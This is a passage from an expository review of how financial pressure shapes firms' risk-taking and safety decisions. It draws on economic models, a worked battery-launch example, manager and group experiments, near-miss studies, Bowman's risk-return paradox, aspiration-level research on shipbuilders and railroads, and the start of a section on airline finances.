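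Small stakes do badly because the casino takes an average of 10% of whatever the gambler bets. One bet of 50 units costs him 5 units on average. If he bet one unit at a time, he would make about 500 bets before the game ended and would almost certainly lose everything. If he had a 55% chance of winning each bet, small stakes would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, while a single large bet would succeed 55% of the time. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, notes that the smallest stakes are best whenever the odds favour the gambler.

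A company that has $50 million and must repay $100 million in June is in a similar position to the gambler if having $90 million by then would be no better than having nothing. If its ordinary business is losing money, one large bet may be its best chance of repaying the debt. If its ordinary business is profitable, patience would be better, but unlike the gambler, who can play indefinitely, the company has only until June.

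Bold play isn't always the best strategy, even in a casino. Schweinsberg showed that other strategies can do better when the house limits the size of a bet, and Chen and colleagues point out that the same can happen when money loses value over time. Bold play also maximizes only the chance of reaching the target, so a company with other reasons to care about its remaining cash may sensibly choose a different strategy.

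### Launching now or waiting

An invented example combines these ideas. Suppose that launching a new battery now would make a company worth $100 million to its owners, unless an accident wipes the company out. Delaying the launch for a redesign would cut the chance of an accident to 2%, but the company would then be worth only $90 million. The real cost of a delay varies greatly between industries and may be hard to estimate, as it is for AI companies.

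Let *p* be the chance of an accident if the company launches now, and *s* the chance that it survives the wait. The owners care only about the average value of their company:

- value of launching now = 100 × (1 − *p*)
- value of delaying = *s* × 0.98 × 90 = 88.2 × *s*

If the company is sure to survive the wait, delaying is worth 88.2, so the owners will delay if the chance of an accident exceeds 11.8%. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving the wait, delaying is worth 44.1, and they will delay only if the chance of an accident exceeds 55.9%. The battery is equally dangerous in both cases, and the owners know exactly how dangerous it is. They accept a higher chance of an accident in the second case because the company might fail during the wait.

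The calculation so far ignores harm to people outside the company. Suppose that an accident would also do $400 million of harm to the public, and that the company would pay none of it because it would have been wiped out. Someone who counted this harm would value launching at 100 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p*, and delaying at *s* × (88.2 − 8), since even the redesigned battery has a 2% chance of causing an accident. The table compares the two choices.

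| Chance of surviving the wait | Owners delay if the accident chance exceeds | Best for everyone to delay if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 82.4% | 16.8% |

The right-hand column also rises, because a company's failure while it waits is a real loss. Some extra risk is therefore reasonable when a firm is weak, but the owners' limit rises much faster.

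At a 30% chance of an accident, a company that is sure to survive will delay, which is also best for everyone. A company with a 50% chance of surviving the wait will launch, because launching is worth 70 to its owners and delaying is worth 44.1. When the public's losses are included, launching is worth −50 and delaying is worth 40.1. Even closing the company immediately, which is worth zero, would be better than launching.

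Full insurance would change the owners' minds if the insurer knew the odds. A fair premium would be $120 million for launching now, more than the company is worth, and $8 million for launching after the redesign. A company short of cash might struggle to pay even the smaller premium.

Boyle and Guthrie (2001), in *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity*, found a similar effect in a more detailed model of investment. A firm can spend $100 on a project whose value keeps changing, and it gains by waiting to see whether the value rises. With guaranteed funding, it should wait until the project is worth $220. But a firm that must pay from its own cash may be unable to afford the project later. It should invest once the project is worth $141 if it has exactly $100 in cash, or $190 if it has $200.

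Other models give the opposite result for firms that don't yet have the money to invest. Grullon, Reppen and colleagues (2022) found that firms with little cash must delay investments longer while they save up. *Investment under Uncertainty with Financial Constraints* also found that saving can cause long delays, but that firms short of cash prefer projects that pay off early. The battery company has already paid for its product and needs the revenue, so it is under pressure to hurry. A company that still had to build its factory might have to wait.

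### Reasons for caution near failure

Owners have a reason to be careful if their business would earn good future profits. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, illustrate this with an imaginary bank that has little capital and poor prospects. It lends to a risky technology start-up because its owners would lose very little if the loan failed. The start-up then becomes the leader of its industry, and lending to it becomes very profitable. The owners now have good future profits to lose, so they will probably avoid further risky loans. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the reverse effect, whether competition had made American banks less valuable and therefore more willing to take risks.

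The battery company would also become more cautious if it owned a bicycle business worth $200 million that an accident would destroy. If the company were sure to survive a delay, its owners would delay once the chance of an accident exceeded 5.3%, compared with 11.8% without the bicycle business. But if a delay gave both businesses a 50% chance of failing, the threshold would be 52.6%, only slightly lower than without the bicycle business, because the delay would threaten that business too.

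This helps explain why some economists predict caution and others predict gambling. Milne and Robertson, in *Firm Behaviour Under the Threat of Liquidation*, modelled a firm that must close if its cash falls to a certain level. The firm becomes more averse to risk as its net worth shrinks, like managers who focus on the survival point in March and Shapira's theory. In this model, the danger comes from swings in the firm's cash, so avoiding risk helps the firm survive but may not benefit its customers.

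In Berg and Heider's model, firms with moderate debt avoid risk and heavily indebted firms seek it. Suppose an owner has 30 in a project, owes 70, and can gamble on gaining or losing 20. If she wins, her stake grows to 50. If she loses, it falls to 10, and lenders who expect her to gamble again will charge her so much that her stake is worth only 5. Gambling is worth 27.5 to her on average, so she prefers to keep her 30. An owner who starts with only 10 has already lost the lenders' trust and has no such reason to hold back. The empirical studies that Berg and Heider surveyed split about evenly between finding that debt raises risk-taking, that it lowers it, and that it first lowers and then raises it.

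Dawid, Ippoliti and Wen (2023), in *Product Innovation Investment under Bankruptcy Threat*, also found a U-shaped pattern, in which the best amount for a firm to spend on developing a new product fell and then rose as its cash increased. Gilpatric and Butler, in *Debt Matters*, concluded that the costs of financial distress could make a firm either avoid risk or seek it. A model can therefore support almost any prediction about a struggling firm unless the modeler specifies how much the firm owes, what it can sell and how long it can wait.

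A firm that becomes more cautious may still become more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, stronger competition brings banks closer to failure, and they may respond by making safer loans. But their profit margins also shrink, which destabilizes them more than the safer loans protect them.

#### Managers, lenders and customers

Managers may be more cautious than owners because a bankruptcy could cost them their jobs. Jensen and Meckling suggested that this matters most to managers who would struggle to find similar work or whose skills are useful mainly at their present firm. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argued that managers' dislike of risk may offset the owners' wish to gamble. But at the battery company, a manager could lose her job through either an accident or a delay. If she cares only about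 keeping it, she would prefer to launch now, with a 70% chance of keeping it, than to wait, with a 49% chance. She would have more reason to wait if people would blame her personally for an accident but not for the company running out of money.

Lenders can restrain a firm by writing conditions into its loans, such as limits on dividends or further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such conditions could ever cover every risky decision, because that would almost require the lenders to run the firm themselves. Lenders also don't always want a delay. Suppose the battery company owes a bank $60 million and has a 30% chance of an accident if it launches now. If the bank would recover nothing from a failed company, launching is worth $42 million to it and delaying only $29.4 million. But if the bank could sell the factory for $40 million after a failure without an accident, delaying would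 be worth $49.4 million. A bank with good collateral may therefore be the most cautious party involved.

Della Seta, Morellec and Zucchi (2019), in *Short-Term Debt and Incentives for Risk-Taking*, found that short loans could lead a struggling firm to take more risk, even though they might seem to give lenders more control because a firm that takes too many risks can't renew them. The firm may have to use up its revenue and cash to cover losses each time it replaces an old loan with a new one. Its shareholders may then gain by taking more risk in the hope of better terms.

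Customers who would leave after an accident give a firm another reason to prevent one. If they were more forgiving, and the battery company would still be worth $40 million after an accident, its owners would delay the launch only if the chance of an accident were above 18.3%, even if the company were sure to survive the delay. Customers can also add to the pressure to launch. Jensen and Meckling noted that computer buyers depend on the maker for repairs and new software, so they care whether the company will last. If a delay makes customers doubt that the battery company will survive, they may buy from someone else and make its failure more likely.

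### Honest estimates and missing tests

In all these models, decision-makers use the same estimate of danger whether or not the firm is short of money. The owners who launch with a 30% chance of an accident know that it is 30%. In the aircraft example, a shortage of money would change the highest risk that decision-makers accept, but not the engineers' estimate of the chance that a part will fail. The models therefore can't explain why an engineer at a failing company might sincerely blame the sensor when a battery overheats.

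These models can explain why a company might stop looking for bad news. Suppose a quick test would show whether the chance of an accident is 5% or 55%, with both results equally likely. A company that was sure to survive would launch after the good result and delay after the bad one, so the test would be worth $3.4 million to its owners. A company with a 50% chance of surviving the wait would launch after either result, since both probabilities are below its limit of 55.9%. Its owners would have no reason to pay for the test, and its files would contain no sign of the greater danger.

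## Experiments and interviews with managers and groups

In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) offered managers a similar gamble twice, changing what would happen if it went wrong. This was part of a larger study of how managers choose between losses. They recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in the US, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and 224 gave usable answers.

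A computer offered each manager pairs of options with the same average result. In a typical first pair, one option was a certain loss of $10 and the other was an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. A manager who gambled might next choose between a certain loss of $10 and a gamble with a 95% chance of losing $20 and a 5% chance of gaining $180. The computer changed the odds until the manager had no preference. Some managers imagined risking their own money. Others acted for their company, with sums 1,000 or 100,000 times as large. All the losses were hypothetical.

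The researchers turned the answers into a number, α, which shows how much worse a loss seems as it grows. In their model, a loss of *x* counts as *x*^α. A manager with no preference between losing $10 for certain and a chance *p* of losing $20 therefore has

α = log(1/*p*) / log 2

If *p* is 50%, α is 1, and a loss twice as large seems twice as bad. If *p* is 70%, α is about 0.5, and the larger loss seems only 1.4 times as bad, so an even chance of avoiding any loss looks attractive. On average, 158 of the 224 managers (71%) had an α below 1, so they tended to gamble when every option fell short of the target. About half had an α below 0.5.

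### When a loss could ruin the company

The researchers gave 75 of these managers, all German or Dutch, another set of choices, beginning with one between a certain loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing. They told the managers that losing $20 million would cause severe cash problems and might bankrupt the company. Earlier choices had involved losses of up to $4 million, which the managers were to assume the company could survive. The totals that Laughhunn and colleagues report imply the following changes.

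| | Cautious when ruin was possible | Gambled when ruin was possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about smaller losses | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Gambled on smaller losses | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Total | 48 | 27 | 75 |

According to the paper's abstract, 64% of the managers switched to caution, but this is the share who were cautious once ruin was possible. Only 21 of the 75 (28%) switched from gambling to caution, and seven switched the other way. The effect was still substantial, since about half of the managers who had gambled on smaller losses stopped gambling when ruin was possible. Many who didn't switch also became less willing to gamble, and α rose for 59 of the 75 managers.

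Part of the change may have come from the size of the loss, since the ruinous loss was five times as large as the biggest one the same managers had considered before. But when the researchers raised the stakes fivefold in two other groups without mentioning bankruptcy, there was no statistically significant change in α. The threat of bankruptcy therefore probably mattered, although those groups were choosing between much smaller sums.

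This experiment matters here because it separates ordinary losses from threats to the company's survival. The answers suggest that managers who gamble more as losses grow can become more careful when the company might not survive, so a firm near bankruptcy may not be the most reckless. March and Shapira later proposed a similar effect in their theory of the survival point.

But only the gamble could ruin the company, so managers could keep it alive by accepting the certain loss. For the battery maker with four months of cash, delay was the greater threat, so managers trying to keep it alive would favour a launch. The experiment shows that many managers avoid risks to their company's survival, but they didn't have to weigh that survival against anyone else's safety.

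The 75 managers also differed widely. Senior managers were more cautious than junior ones, especially when ruin was possible, and Dutch managers were more cautious than German ones. The difference between countries was larger than that between ranks. Airline managers were among the most willing to gamble even when the company might fail. With so few managers from each industry, this is weak evidence about airlines in general, but it is a reason not to use the average answer to predict what a particular board would do.

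### How managers describe risk

The choices in this experiment came with exact odds, and managers may not think about their work in those terms. March and Shapira found that managers are insensitive to estimates of probability and sharply distinguish taking risks from gambling. They concluded that managers take risks and have preferences about them, but don't decide by weighing each option's average result against the spread of its possible results.

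In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later surveyed 700 managers about their attitudes to risk and how they had made decisions under uncertainty. The managers imagined how events might unfold instead of estimating probabilities, and they kept revising their plans as circumstances changed. They also had a strong need to stay in control and to avoid especially dangerous outcomes.

This is consistent with the caution about ruin, but it also suggests a limit to experiments with gambles, because people can't improve the odds of a lottery after choosing it. A manager who launches a battery that may be unsafe can expect to monitor complaints, replace a supplier and recall the product if necessary. She may see the launch as a manageable risk, even if she would refuse a lottery with the same odds. That belief would be most dangerous in a company too short of cash to pay for a recall.

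Managers tend to imagine events rather than estimate probabilities, so someone investigating a bad decision could ask which outcomes an executive had imagined and whether a fatal accident was among them.

### Groups under threat

Boards and safety committees make decisions as groups, so testing managers individually misses much of what threat rigidity theory predicts. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, tested the theory with 24 groups in a management simulation. Under threat, the groups used less information, as Staw and colleagues had predicted, but influence did not become concentrated among fewer members. The simulation resembles a company in trouble more closely than most group experiments do, though it could not put any participant's real employer at risk.

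Small-group experiments by Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, also counted against the prediction about control. Under stress, both leaders and members became more receptive to information from others. A leader may therefore make the final decision and still listen more than usual. This would help a tester who has found a fault, if she can reach the leader.

Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve gave some groups a shared label to make them more cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem. Groups given both treatments made poor decisions. In a later experiment, groups in the same conditions made better decisions if the researchers had first given them an excuse for doing badly. This suggests that the members were partly trying to protect the group's image. Staff at a failing company may have the same motive, but the experiments did not threaten anyone's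 money or job.

*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* comes closer to a financial threat, because its simulation included competition over scarce resources. Its groups solved problems less well after large increases in perceived threat. However, problem-solving also worsened in groups with high and rising cohesion, whether or not perceived threat had increased much. The researchers measured perceived threat rather than controlling it, so some groups may have felt more threatened because they were already doing badly.

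Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, surveyed 754 employees of a technology company before, during and after it cut its workforce, and interviewed 83 of them. The company had more than 30,000 staff and had announced cuts of 12–15% after disappointing profits and a radical shift in its main market.

The employees' average rating of creativity at work fell from 2.73 before the cuts to 2.35 when the cuts were about 60% complete. It was still below its starting level five months after the cuts were due to end, although productivity ratings had recovered. The conditions that support creative work also deteriorated and then improved modestly. The survey's measure of those conditions covers the flow of ideas, fair judgment of ideas and willingness to challenge colleagues, all of which also matter when somebody has bad news about safety.

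Output at such a company could therefore look normal again while people were still reluctant to raise awkward questions. But the researchers did not measure safety, and the company was large and not close to failure. Each survey reached a different sample of staff, and no more than 37% of those approached replied to any survey after the first. If the most discouraged employees were less likely to answer, the true decline may have been larger.

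### Taking a side

Other experiments test whether people who want a certain answer can still judge the evidence fairly. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for an outsider who might invest in it.

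Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap is small, but all the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form included "Auditor independence and bias".

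In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients and then gave the researchers a private valuation, which was supposed to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by eight professors.

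The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents estimated that it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents estimated that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which would explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The agents also had little idea whether their valuations were accurate, since those with accurate valuations were no more likely to bet on them than the others were.

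Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even agents with a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were biased. In a third experiment, all agents received the same fee, and the researchers varied how well they knew their clients. This had no significant effect either, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by about $5 million.

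An engineer at a failing company may therefore sincerely underestimate a danger without expecting any reward for doing so, because she is loyal to the company and has probably spent months defending its product. An engineer at a rich company can be just as loyal, though. The experiments show how easily loyalty can distort a judgment, but not that a shortage of money distorts it further. The closest they came to testing this was changing the agents' pay, and a possible gain of $10 is a poor substitute for the fear of losing a job.

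Pay did affect the advice that clients saw. About half of the agents in the other two conditions endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. Most of the changes these agents recommended would have made the valuation more extreme. If the same happens in a struggling company, money may influence what people write in a report more than what they privately believe, and an investigator with only the report could wrongly assume that it shows what they believe.

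### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. People often take it as a sign that all is well, when they should treat it as evidence of danger. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

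In further studies, people who learned of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. In one version, Dillon and Tinsley paid students according to their results in a simulated mission. The students made daily decisions and could look up estimates of how likely the vehicle's wheels were to be damaged. The near-miss group and the comparison group read background material that differed by one paragraph.

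Those who read about the near misses felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. This doesn't quite fit the simple division between judging a danger and accepting it. In the aircraft example, an inspector could still estimate the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 but worry less about it after several uneventful flights. A company that asked only for the estimate would not notice that the inspector had become less worried.

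*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. According to the abstract, people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but may become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Managers could take the same two overheated batteries as evidence that the casing contained the heat or that the next one may catch fire. Those who need a March launch have a reason to prefer the first interpretation, but these experiments did not test whether financial trouble makes them choose it.

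Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes risky decisions after near misses to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such events end badly. If so, comparing each near miss with the record of similar events should help, but a company that is short of money may stop paying for someone to keep that record.

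The effect doesn't always appear. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people play 18 rounds with a wheel of 18 fields, one of which cost them most of that round's money if the wheel stopped there. They could trade insurance against the loss, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random. A near-loss occurred when the wheel stopped next to the losing field.

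Near-losses didn't significantly change how much participants valued the insurance when a random number set the price. But when participants traded with one another, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss and offered about 0.26 units more (the average bid across the experiment was 2.2). Heinrich and colleagues suggest that people were partly reacting to what they expected other traders to do.

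The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The players knew that the chance of losing was always 1 in 18, so they learned nothing new about the risk when the wheel stopped beside the losing field. Engineers rarely know the odds of a failure, and a near miss may be the best evidence they have. Heinrich and colleagues also cite an experiment in which players became more cautious if the wheel stopped just before the losing field, which may feel like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if it stopped just after. Most of the near-losses in their own study were of the first kind.

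### From the laboratory to a board facing insolvency

Using students as subjects is probably not the greatest weakness of these experiments. *Managerial risk-taking*, a study in Madras, found no significant difference in risk-taking between managers, MBA students and other employees, and Dillon and Tinsley's result held for NASA staff as well as students. However, the Madras study used general tests of risk-taking, so people with experience of insolvency might still differ from students.

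The small stakes are a more serious problem. Laughhunn and colleagues warned that managers might behave differently with real losses, and researchers can't ethically impose losses large enough to threaten a participant's employer. The direction of any difference is also unclear. Directors who could lose their reputations may examine a test report more carefully than a student would for $3, or they may be much more eager to believe good news.

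The managers in the ruin experiment also had to choose between options on a screen, whereas a board can look for others, such as asking a lender for more time, selling a division or launching in one city first. A board can also take months to decide, and each week without an accident may make the product seem safer. An experiment lasting an hour or two is better at identifying a tendency than at showing how much of it remains after months of argument with lawyers, lenders and engineers.

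None of these experiments directly tested whether survival pressure changes a safety judgment. To do so, a researcher could give managers the same ambiguous report of overheated batteries and tell half of them that the company has four months of cash and the other half that it has five years. A delay would threaten the company only in the four-month group. Each manager would estimate the chance of a fire and then decide whether to launch. Such a test could include thousands of managers. *What is risk to managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) reports an online experiment on how 4,287 managers from small and medium-sized Danish firms perceive risk.

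## Risk-taking by firms below their profit targets

Company accounts cover thousands of firms with real money at stake, which no experiment can match. Researchers use these accounts to infer how willing firms are to take risks, for example from how much their profits vary from year to year or how much they spend on research.

Much of this work began with *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (Bowman, 1980). Bowman calculated the average return on equity (profit after tax divided by the shareholders' stake) of each of 1,572 companies in 85 industries from 1968 to 1976. He measured each company's risk by how much its return varied over those nine years. Economists generally assumed that managers take a bigger risk only for a bigger expected reward, so companies with higher returns should also have had more variable returns.

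In 56 of the 85 industries, Bowman found that companies with above-average returns for their industry tended to have steady profits, and those with poor returns tended to have unstable ones. In air transport, 14 of the 18 companies fitted this pattern. The expected pattern, in which higher returns go with less stable profits, appeared in 21 industries, and eight were ties. Bowman also reported an unpublished study by Michael Treacy, who found a negative link between returns and the instability of profits in 43 of 54 industries, and in 39 after allowing for the size of the firms.

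Bowman thought that good managers might achieve higher and steadier profits, or that successful firms might use their accounts to smooth out bad years. He also suggested, drawing on Cyert and March, that less profitable firms might be pushed into riskier commitments. A large set of US company accounts fits this last suggestion. Among firms below their target return, the less profitable ones had more variable returns, while among firms above their target, the more profitable ones had more variable returns. Prospect theory predicts this pattern if managers treat the target as their reference point.

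*Dynamic and risk measurement perspectives on Bowman's risk-return paradox for strategic management* (Figenbaum and Thomas, 1986) found the paradox in the 1970s but showed that it was not stable over time. *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy* went further, arguing that any such result is specific to the data and years a researcher chooses.

### How bad luck can look like gambling

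Bowman noticed that an occasional loss lowers a company's average return and makes its returns more variable. The paradox could therefore appear even if no manager had gambled.

Suppose 100 identical firms each have a 10% chance of a bad year every year. They earn 10% in a normal year and lose 20% in a bad one, so they all face the same risk and have the same long-run average return of 7%. The table shows what a researcher should expect after nine years. One more firm would probably have had four or more bad years.

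| Bad years out of nine | Number of firms | Average return | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 39 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| 2 | 17 | 3.3% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0% | 14.1 |

The firms in the table differ only in luck, but those at the bottom look like unprofitable risk-takers and those at the top look both safe and well run. This happens because returns are skewed, with bad years falling much further below the average than good years rise above it. If the firms instead earned 4% in a normal year and had a 10% chance of a windfall year at 34%, their long-run average would still be 7%, but the firms with the highest returns would look the riskiest.

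Real returns seem to be skewed in the direction that creates the paradox. Henkel (2000), in *The Risk-Return Fallacy*, found a significant negative skew in the returns of German firms. That skew alone could produce a link between risk and return about as strong as the one in the data, even if the firms were otherwise identical. A later article, *The risk-return paradox for strategic management* (2009), introduced a method for separating the true link from the spurious one and concluded that skewness explained, on average, more than half of the observed link. This leaves room for some real effect, but a much smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

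Even the remaining link may not come from gambling. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?*, a study of 2,681 US firms, suggests that poor performers are more vulnerable to outside shocks. If the price of lithium rises, a battery maker with loyal customers can charge them more, while a weaker rival may have to absorb the cost and report a loss. The rival's profits would then swing more even if both companies made the same decisions.

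### Calculating a target from the accounts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring a particular decision, such as building a factory, and checking whether it follows a disappointing year. They rarely know what result managers hoped for, so they estimate it.

Audia and Greve calculated two aspiration levels for each firm. The social one was the average result of the other firms in the same year. The historical one was a weighted average of the firm's own past results, which they updated every year. For return on assets (profit divided by everything the firm owns), the weights that best fitted their data were 0.3 and 0.7:

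new target = 0.3 × old target + 0.7 × latest result

A firm that aimed for 8% and earned 4% would therefore aim for 5.2% next time. If it earned 4% again, it would be only 1.2 percentage points short. Audia and Greve used separate variables for results above and below the target, so they could measure a firm's response to a shortfall separately from its response to a success.

This method can make a failing firm appear close to meeting its target. Suppose a firm with a target of 8% loses 10% every year. In the first year it is 18 points below its target. By the fourth year its target has fallen to about −9.5%, so it is only half a point short, although it has lost money for four years and may be close to bankruptcy. A shortfall from the historical target measures how far a firm has fallen below its recent performance, so researchers need another measure, such as Altman's Z, to assess how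 close it is to failure.

### After a missed target

Firms that miss a target tend to search more and change more, though how much depends on the firm and the type of change. The clearest evidence concerns research and development (R&D). In *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, Gentry (2012) summarized several studies as finding that firms tend to raise R&D intensity (the share of their resources that goes to R&D) when results fall below aspirations and reduce it when results exceed them.

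One of those studies, Chen and Miller's *Situational and institutional determinants of firms' R&D search intensity* (2007), also found that each firm had a stable pattern of R&D spending. Part of any year's budget therefore reflects habit rather than the latest results. Chen's *Firms' technological search behaviors* examined US manufacturers from 1980 to 2001 and found that search increased the further results were above or below aspirations. This agrees with Gentry's summary for firms that missed their targets but not for firms that beat them.

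Some of the apparent response may come from how studies measure R&D. If a study divides R&D spending by sales, and a firm keeps spending $5 million while its sales fall from $100 million to $80 million, its R&D intensity rises from 5% to 6.25% without any decision to do more R&D.

Managers of firms below their targets may spend more on the search for new ideas but still hesitate to risk the business on them. Audia and Greve describe Greve's earlier work on shipbuilders, which found that firms below their targets spent more on R&D but were no more likely to launch innovations. Radio stations with poor results changed their formats more often, but this effect disappeared for the riskiest changes.

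Audia and Greve's own study shows how much a firm's response can depend on its resources. They followed 11 publicly listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, with 178 yearly observations. The smallest had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. Expanding a shipyard is risky because the machinery is specialized and hard to sell, demand for ships fluctuates, and the firms had guaranteed their workers lifetime employment.

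Audia and Greve found that small and large firms responded in opposite ways to missing their historical target for return on equity. Their estimates imply that falling ten points below target would leave the smallest firm with about 7% less machinery at the end of the next year than if it had met the target, and the largest with about 31% more. The effect changes from negative to positive at about 1,600 employees. When the researchers treated all the firms alike, missing the target had no significant effect on machinery. On a broader measure of expansion, which included buildings and workers, the largest firms either expanded more after a shortfall or showed no clear response, depending on how profit was measured.

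Falling behind other shipbuilders did not affect a firm's risk-taking. Audia and Greve suggest that managers compared each yard with its own past performance because the yards were so different from one another.

The difference between large and small firms fits March and Shapira's idea that managers of a vulnerable firm focus on the survival point. Audia and Greve controlled for each firm's cash flow, so the small shipbuilders' caution probably did not come only from a shortage of cash that year. They also found that expansion increased the debts of small firms but not of large ones, which suggests that expansion was more dangerous for small firms. But the sample had only 11 companies, and size is only a rough guide to how close a firm is to failure, since a small firm with no debts may be safer than a large one with heavy debts.

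*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, which combined 263 estimates from 156 studies, also found that firms' responses vary with their context and with the outcome researchers measure. Another meta-analysis, *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, suggests that many of the conflicts between studies disappear once researchers separate different kinds of feedback, action and conditions. Neither synthesis supports a general rule that managers become reckless after missing a target, and a missed target is a poor basis for predicting what a particular firm will do.

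### Close to bankruptcy

Firms near bankruptcy tend to hold back from expensive ventures. In *Performance feedback view of the timing of acquisitions, direction of diversification*, Iyer examined when US manufacturers bought other companies between 1980 and 2000. Firms with more slack (spare resources) made more acquisitions, while firms in financial distress made fewer, as threat rigidity predicts. In a second set of acquisitions, from 1984 to 1996, Iyer found that firms below their profit targets tended to buy companies in their own line of business, but those that stayed below for a long time were more likely to buy into a different one. Repeatedly missing targets therefore seems to make firms search more widely for a remedy.

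R&D spending shows a similar split. Among 274 electronics firms listed in Taiwan from 1999 to 2008, firms spent more on R&D when their results differed from their targets, but less when they were close to bankruptcy. A study that grouped both kinds of firm together as "poor performers" could easily have found no effect.

The evidence is less consistent when researchers measure risk by how much a firm's income varies. Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, were the first to test March and Shapira's model with company data. They sorted firms by performance, and their lowest group contained the 10% with the worst scores on Altman's measure of bankruptcy risk. According to Audia and Greve's review, worse results went with more risk in every group, including this one, though the size of the effect differed between groups. The model predicts instead that managers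 close to the survival point will become more cautious.

*Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* found the reverse: worse results led to less risk in 344 low-performing firms from 19 manufacturing industries. Sales at those firms had fallen in at least four of seven years, which does not necessarily mean the firms were close to bankruptcy. Audia and Greve thought such differences in how researchers choose low-performing firms might explain the conflicting results.

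The objection about vulnerability also applies to Miller and Chen's result. A firm near bankruptcy may lose a major customer or have to sell a division at a bad price, and its income will then swing whether or not its managers gamble. The unstable incomes that Miller and Chen found are therefore not proof that managers were gambling for resurrection. An acquisition is a more reliable sign of intent, because somebody has to decide to make it.

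### Why these risks say little about safety

Firms' caution about spending on acquisitions and factories is weak evidence that they are cautious about safety, since skipping an inspection saves money. Bromiley (2016), in *Is R&D risky?*, noted that many studies use research spending to measure risk-taking and questioned whether this is valid.

Measuring risk-taking by spending can make a dangerous decision look cautious. Suppose the battery maker with four months of cash cancels its $20 million redesign and ships the battery that overheats. Its R&D spending falls, so a researcher would count it as more cautious, whereas paying for the redesign would count as taking a larger risk. A shipyard that puts off buying new machinery would also look cautious in Audia and Greve's data, even if its workers had to keep using a worn-out crane.

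To learn about safety, researchers need to link firms' financial accounts to records of harm or dangerous conduct, as airline studies do when they compare profit shortfalls with accident rates.

### Railroads with a target for accidents

An organization can also have a target for safety itself. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, compared the accident rates of US Class 1 freight railroads, the country's largest, with the rates the railroads might have aimed for. They then analysed the cost of the railroads' accidents from 1975 to 2001 to see whose experience helped each railroad most.

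A railroad benefited more from its own experience of running trains and of accidents when its accident rate was close to its aspiration level, and more from other railroads' experience as the rate moved away from that level. Dahlin and Baum took this as evidence that organizations refine what they already do when results are near the target and look beyond their own practices when results are far from it.

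This is the search that Cyert and March described, although an unexpected accident rate, rather than a disappointing profit, set it off. The study suggests that a company with a safety target may look outside for answers when its accident record changes, but it does not show how a railroad short of money would learn. Managers might be slower to look outside if they were also dealing with a profit shortfall, but testing that would require data on both safety and profit targets at once.

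In a related chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways for an organization to learn from failures. It can analyse its own accidents, copy what others did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident, or follow new regulations based on an agency's study of accidents across the system. A shortage of money could affect these differently. A railroad that had dismissed its own investigators could still read an agency's report on another company's derailment, but it would need money to replace the same faulty part on its own trains.

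## Airline finances and accident rates

Airlines provide the best statistical evidence on money and safety. Even privately held US airlines must disclose their financial results, and the NTSB keeps detailed records of accidents, so researchers can compare an airline's profits in one year with its accidents in the next. This is very hard to do in most industries.

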